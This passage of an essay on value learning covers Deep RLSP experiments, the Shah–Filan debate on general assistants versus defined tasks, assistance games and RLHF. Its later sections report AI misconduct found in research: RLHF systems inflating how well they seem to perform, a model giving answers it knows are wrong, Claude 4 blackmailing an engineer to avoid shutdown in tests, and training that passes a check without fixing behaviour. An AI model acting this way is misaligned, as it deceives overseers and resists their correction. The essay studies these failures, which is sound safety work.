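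Deep RLSP behaved the same way as the exact algorithm on the 2019 gridworlds with the original features. The team balanced the stated and inferred rewards by increasing the weight on the inferred one until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they knew the stated reward was wrong, which a designer would not normally know.

They then tested the method on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics engine. They trained an expert on the true reward, took a state from its performance, and tried to recover the behaviour from that state. They compared the method with a simpler one that rewarded the agent for resembling the observed state, without simulating any past, and with GAIL, an established imitation method that also received the expert's action and the state that followed. The table gives the average true reward over three runs when each method had a single example.

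| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Resemble the state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, falls cost reward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

With ten states, Deep RLSP reached 52% of the expert's reward for running forwards and 59% for running backwards. This is impressive for so little data, but simulating the past contributed little, since the simpler method did better on four of the five tasks when given one state. Each state also includes the speed of every joint, so a single state from a running cheetah already shows its direction and speed.

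Simulating the past mattered more for unusual skills. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though it sometimes fell over. Rewarding the cheetah only for resembling that state produced nothing like the original skill. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to reproduce jumping well. The learned rewards for these skills were good enough to guide limited training, but when the team trained new policies to maximise them more thoroughly, the results got worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

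Little work from 2025 and 2026 seems to infer preferences from an environment in this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, assume that the observer watches the person's choices over time. The closest recent work is on robots that tidy up. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot decides where to put new objects based on how a user has already arranged part of a room and any earlier observations of the user's arrangements. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) tries to base such decisions on interpretable reasons for how people organise their homes, and finds that weighting those reasons according to participants' answers produces arrangements people prefer. Both deal with where objects should go, a narrower problem than working out what a robot should leave alone.

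## A generally helpful assistant or a well-defined task: Shah and Filan on value learning

The bias-learning project was Shah's first research after joining CHAI, and by the time of the interview he no longer accepted his reason for starting it. He told Filan that he had expected a superintelligent system to look like an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a number to every outcome and takes the action with the highest average score. On that view, only the numbers remained to be decided, so safety researchers would need to supply the right ones. Inverse reinforcement learning was a natural way to find them, and human bias was the obvious obstacle.

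By December 2020 Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and having a machine optimise it perfectly would not work on its own. He was not at all convinced that his paper would matter for aligning advanced AI, and said he would not bet on it. Filan suggested that watching people attempt a task might be a fifth of what a helpful system does to understand that task. Shah said he had imagined much less. He still expected some good plans to involve learning what people want, and thought these would have to account for bias at some point. But it seemed less important to him now whether a machine could learn systematic biases from data.

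He later gave another reason to doubt the original plan. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he argued that even if the reward function is correct, a neural network trained on it won't necessarily end up pursuing it.

### The cake and the seat belt

Filan pointed out that people rarely get what they want by demonstrating it. For example, he said, nobody gets video-conferencing software by relaying sound and pictures by hand. Shah replied that the method did not depend on deliberate demonstrations, and compared it to a magic camera that secretly watches someone go about their day.

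Suppose the camera records the person eating cake. A system that treats every action as intended might infer that they care little about their health, when in fact they gave in to a craving and would, on reflection, choose a long life. Filan objected that people can value their lives and still eat cake, and that the same camera would record them fastening a seat belt. Shah conceded the point about cake but maintained that the system could still make this kind of inference. If it assumes that people choose perfectly, it can explain both observations by concluding that the person minds dying in a violent accident but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

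Such a system can keep adding distinctions as long as the behaviour stays inconsistent, so more footage does not force it to treat any of the behaviour as a mistake. It ends up close to Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, in which people always want exactly what they do. Shah still thought a helpful system would have to handle this part of the bias problem.

### An assistant that asks

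Shah's alternative was a system that behaves like a good personal assistant. It would have superhuman abilities in some areas but still be unsure what its user wants. If someone asked it to design a city, it would read books on city design, study earlier planners' work and perhaps survey the future residents. It would check its plans with the user from time to time. If the user objected, it would explain which preference it had assumed and offer to change the design. The system could learn some common sense from watching a single person, but it would not learn what a good city looks like that way.

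Shah still held this view in 2023, when he told Wiblin that alignment does not have to mean instilling all of human values in a machine and then letting it act on its own. He said the machine can hold back where people are uncertain about what they want.

Shah thought that assistance games, formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, were a crisp formal account of helpfulness, although they rest on some false assumptions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set out the standard definition. The game begins with a random draw of a starting situation and a goal θ, which only the person sees. At each step the person and the assistant both act, the world changes, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The assistant chooses its actions from the history of situations and actions so far. That history contains no rewards, so it can learn about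 θ only from what the person does. The two players try to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and γ is again the discount factor.

The assistant asks a question when doing so raises its expected reward, even though the definition doesn't mention questions. Suppose it doesn't know whether its user wants a tram line or a ring road. The right choice gives a reward of 10, the wrong one gives 0, and asking subtracts 1 for lost time. If the assistant is 60% sure of the tram, guessing gives an average reward of 6 and asking gives 9, so it asks. If it is 95% sure, guessing gives 9.5, so it goes ahead without asking. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the city will get land for either project, asking now subtracts 1 for certain, while waiting until the land comes through subtracts 0.1 on average,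 so the assistant waits. Shah particularly liked this feature, since a helpful assistant should not start by listing every question that might ever arise.

Even with this calculation, the assistant has to account for human bias, because it needs a model of the person's planner to learn θ from their actions.

### Planning a city

Filan found the idea of a product that learns what you value and then generally improves your life a little scary. He wanted researchers to aim first at a system that does one well-defined task, such as planning a city.

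Filan argued that when researchers state their aim, others can check whether the research serves it. Shah agreed, and complained that papers with precisely stated aims are hard to publish.

Filan also thought planning a city must be easier than improving someone's life in every way, because a system that did that would occasionally have to plan a city too. Shah agreed as far as capability was concerned, but he thought safety comes mostly from the system trying to help, which it can do at any level of competence. An early assistant might only schedule meetings. More general ones would have to know their limits, or they would ruin things without realising it. This requirement partly supports Filan's case for a well-defined task, because the skills such a task needs are known in advance and a general assistant has to judge its own competence in each new case.

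The remaining issue was whether people could judge success. Filan doubted that they could tell whether their lives had improved as easily as they can see whether a city exists and roughly how good it is. Shah thought they could, since people who hire personal assistants presumably know whether those assistants help. An AI might trick its user into believing that life was better, but it could also trick them about a city. When Filan replied that human assistants get specific tasks, such as doing someone's taxes, Shah gave an example from his own newsletter. He had remarked that its plain template should have a nicer design. Two people who helped run the newsletter started working on it, occasionally sent him a plan to approve, and eventually produced a new design.

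The two positions overlap. Filan allowed that the task might be as vague as building a thriving city, which would require any system to find out what people like in a city, and Shah wanted his assistant to obey explicit instructions. They still differ over whether people can reliably judge general help and whether helpfulness is one skill that a machine could learn once and apply everywhere.

### Whether people can tell

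Language models offer evidence on people's judgement, because AI companies train them partly on human ratings of their answers. After learning from large amounts of text and from examples of good answers, a model typically goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare answers, and developers fit a reward function r to their choices, usually by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

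They then train the model to give answers that r scores highly. Fitting r assumes that annotators choose between two answers by the Boltzmann rule, so if they regularly favour a confident answer over a correct one, r gives confidence a higher score, as if they wanted it.

This is quite different from the assistant Shah describes. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF rewards a single well-rated reply, which discourages the model from hedging or asking what the user meant.

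RLHF can also reward an AI for appearing to perform well. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when evaluators see only part of what an AI does. Their evaluators follow the Boltzmann rule, but judge the AI by what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues proved that under certain conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it was, puts too much effort into making a good impression, or does both. If developers know what the evaluators can see and allow for it, the feedback sometimes determines the true rewards up to a constant. In other realistic cases, it leaves an ambiguity that further feedback cannot remove.

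This weakens Shah's argument from people who hire assistants, but it supports his remark that an AI could fool someone about a city too. A client can inspect the streets and never see the drains, so a planner trained on the client's approval has a reason to skimp on drains. The remedy is a test that does not depend on the client's impression. For a coding assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest running the program on test cases the user never sees. Such tests are easier to write for a defined task, which supports Filan's position.

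Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) relied on that advantage in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, search for ways to train out ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Because public benchmarks already measure these failures, the fixes could be scored without a human judge. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work safer to automate than research whose results are hard to check, where flawed human judgement could let errors through.

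Shah's later work does not assume that people can judge without help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and people who examine them do not find the errors. Shah and his colleagues expect supervision to become harder as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, and they propose using AI to help with the checking.

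Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Overseers who read a model's answers and written reasoning could therefore miss more of what it is doing. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on tools that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

### Assistance games at scale

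In an assistance game, the score depends on whether the person gets what they want, even if they don't notice, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them. But good strategies are hard to find. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that computing the best joint strategy is intractable in general, and proposes learning methods for a subclass called communication games.

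Other researchers have settled for strategies that work well in practice. Earlier experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, while Laidlaw and colleagues built a game based on the block-building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

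A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the team warn that such an assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could collect the points itself. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

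The assistant also needed simulated people to practise with, which again raised the choice between assuming a planner and learning one. A simulated builder close to Boltzmann-rational predicted real players' actions badly and worked much too fast, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes when real players finished 25%. A network trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions predicted actions well but finished only 9%. The team chose a combination that plans towards the goal while staying close to the recorded habits. It finished 26%, and assistants trained with builders of this type generally did best. The bias-learning paper had called for this kind of middle ground.

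The next table compares assistants working with that simulated builder, and adds the average helpfulness ratings that real players gave in a separate study.

| Assistant | Share of house it built | Builder's actions | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next move | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
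| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove similar ones.

The comparison leaves out full RLHF, which is hard to apply here because people can't easily judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. The game also resembles Filan's defined task more than Shah's general assistant, since it has a finished plan and a count of correct blocks. The assistant can't ask questions and can only move, place blocks, break them or wait.

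For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a game in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the task was completed in the conversation. This setup should reward clarifying questions, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated user resembles real ones and how hard the judge is to fool.

### Whether helpfulness carries over

Shah told Filan that helpfulness seemed to have a core that does not depend on the domain. If he is right, an assistant that learns to behave well in one setting should also behave well in others. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's attempts to train its Claude models, though that evidence is more about avoiding harmful acts than being useful.

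Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. Good conduct did not carry over by default to fictional tests that let the model act through software tools, where it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this largely to gaps in the training, which left the model to fall back on what it had absorbed from text about how AIs behave.

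The obvious fix was to train on similar dilemmas. About 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) brought it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of a quite different kind, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misconduct on separate audits. This complicates Filan's case for checkable tasks, since a system can pass a check without having the quality it was meant to measure.

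Anthropic also states its intentions in writing, whereas value learning would infer them from behaviour. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and conduct the company wants. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

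Lindsey, writing seven months later, is less encouraging, and says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues themselves observed that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which may mean that part of its good conduct depended on the name.

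These findings are compatible. Some training generalizes widely, but developers cannot count on it, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their better methods work. They also acknowledge that their tests could miss situations in which the model would still cause harm. Chen and colleagues' work suggests a way to make progress without a common core. Their agents tackled one failure at a time, and the best fixes also worked on tests not used in the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But someone must first identify and measure each failure, and a general disposition to help would matter most in cases nobody has thought of.

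### What a helpful AI would leave unsolved

Shah ended the interview by saying that if researchers succeeded in making AI helpful in this general way, there would no longer be any existential risk. Taken literally, this is too strong. The assistance game has only one person in it, and the assistant serves whatever goal that person has. If the person wants to release a plague, a perfect assistant would help them do it more effectively than a poor one. The game also leaves out conflict between people, each of whom might have their own assistant.

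Shah said much the same in 2023, when he told Wiblin that a technical solution might not be enough because of misuse and what he called structural risks, such as authoritarian rule and war between great powers. He did not expect a solution backed by anything like a proof, and thought it plausible that a company would build a dangerous system using a worse method than experts would have recommended. Wiblin and Harris quote him as expecting most of his impact to come from advising an AI company, probably DeepMind, on which methods to use.

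The 2025 DeepMind plan distinguishes four sources of severe harm: misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user directs the AI to do damage. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not intend. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to a single system would have prevented the harm. If Shah's 2020 project succeeded, it would mainly address misalignment, along with some mistakes if the assistant knew its limits.

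In 2020 Shah spoke of an AI that tries to help its user. In the plan, Shah and colleagues instead define both misuse and misalignment by what the developer intended, so a system that refuses to help a user attack a power grid is working properly. They do not assume that training will succeed. As a second line of defence, they treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.
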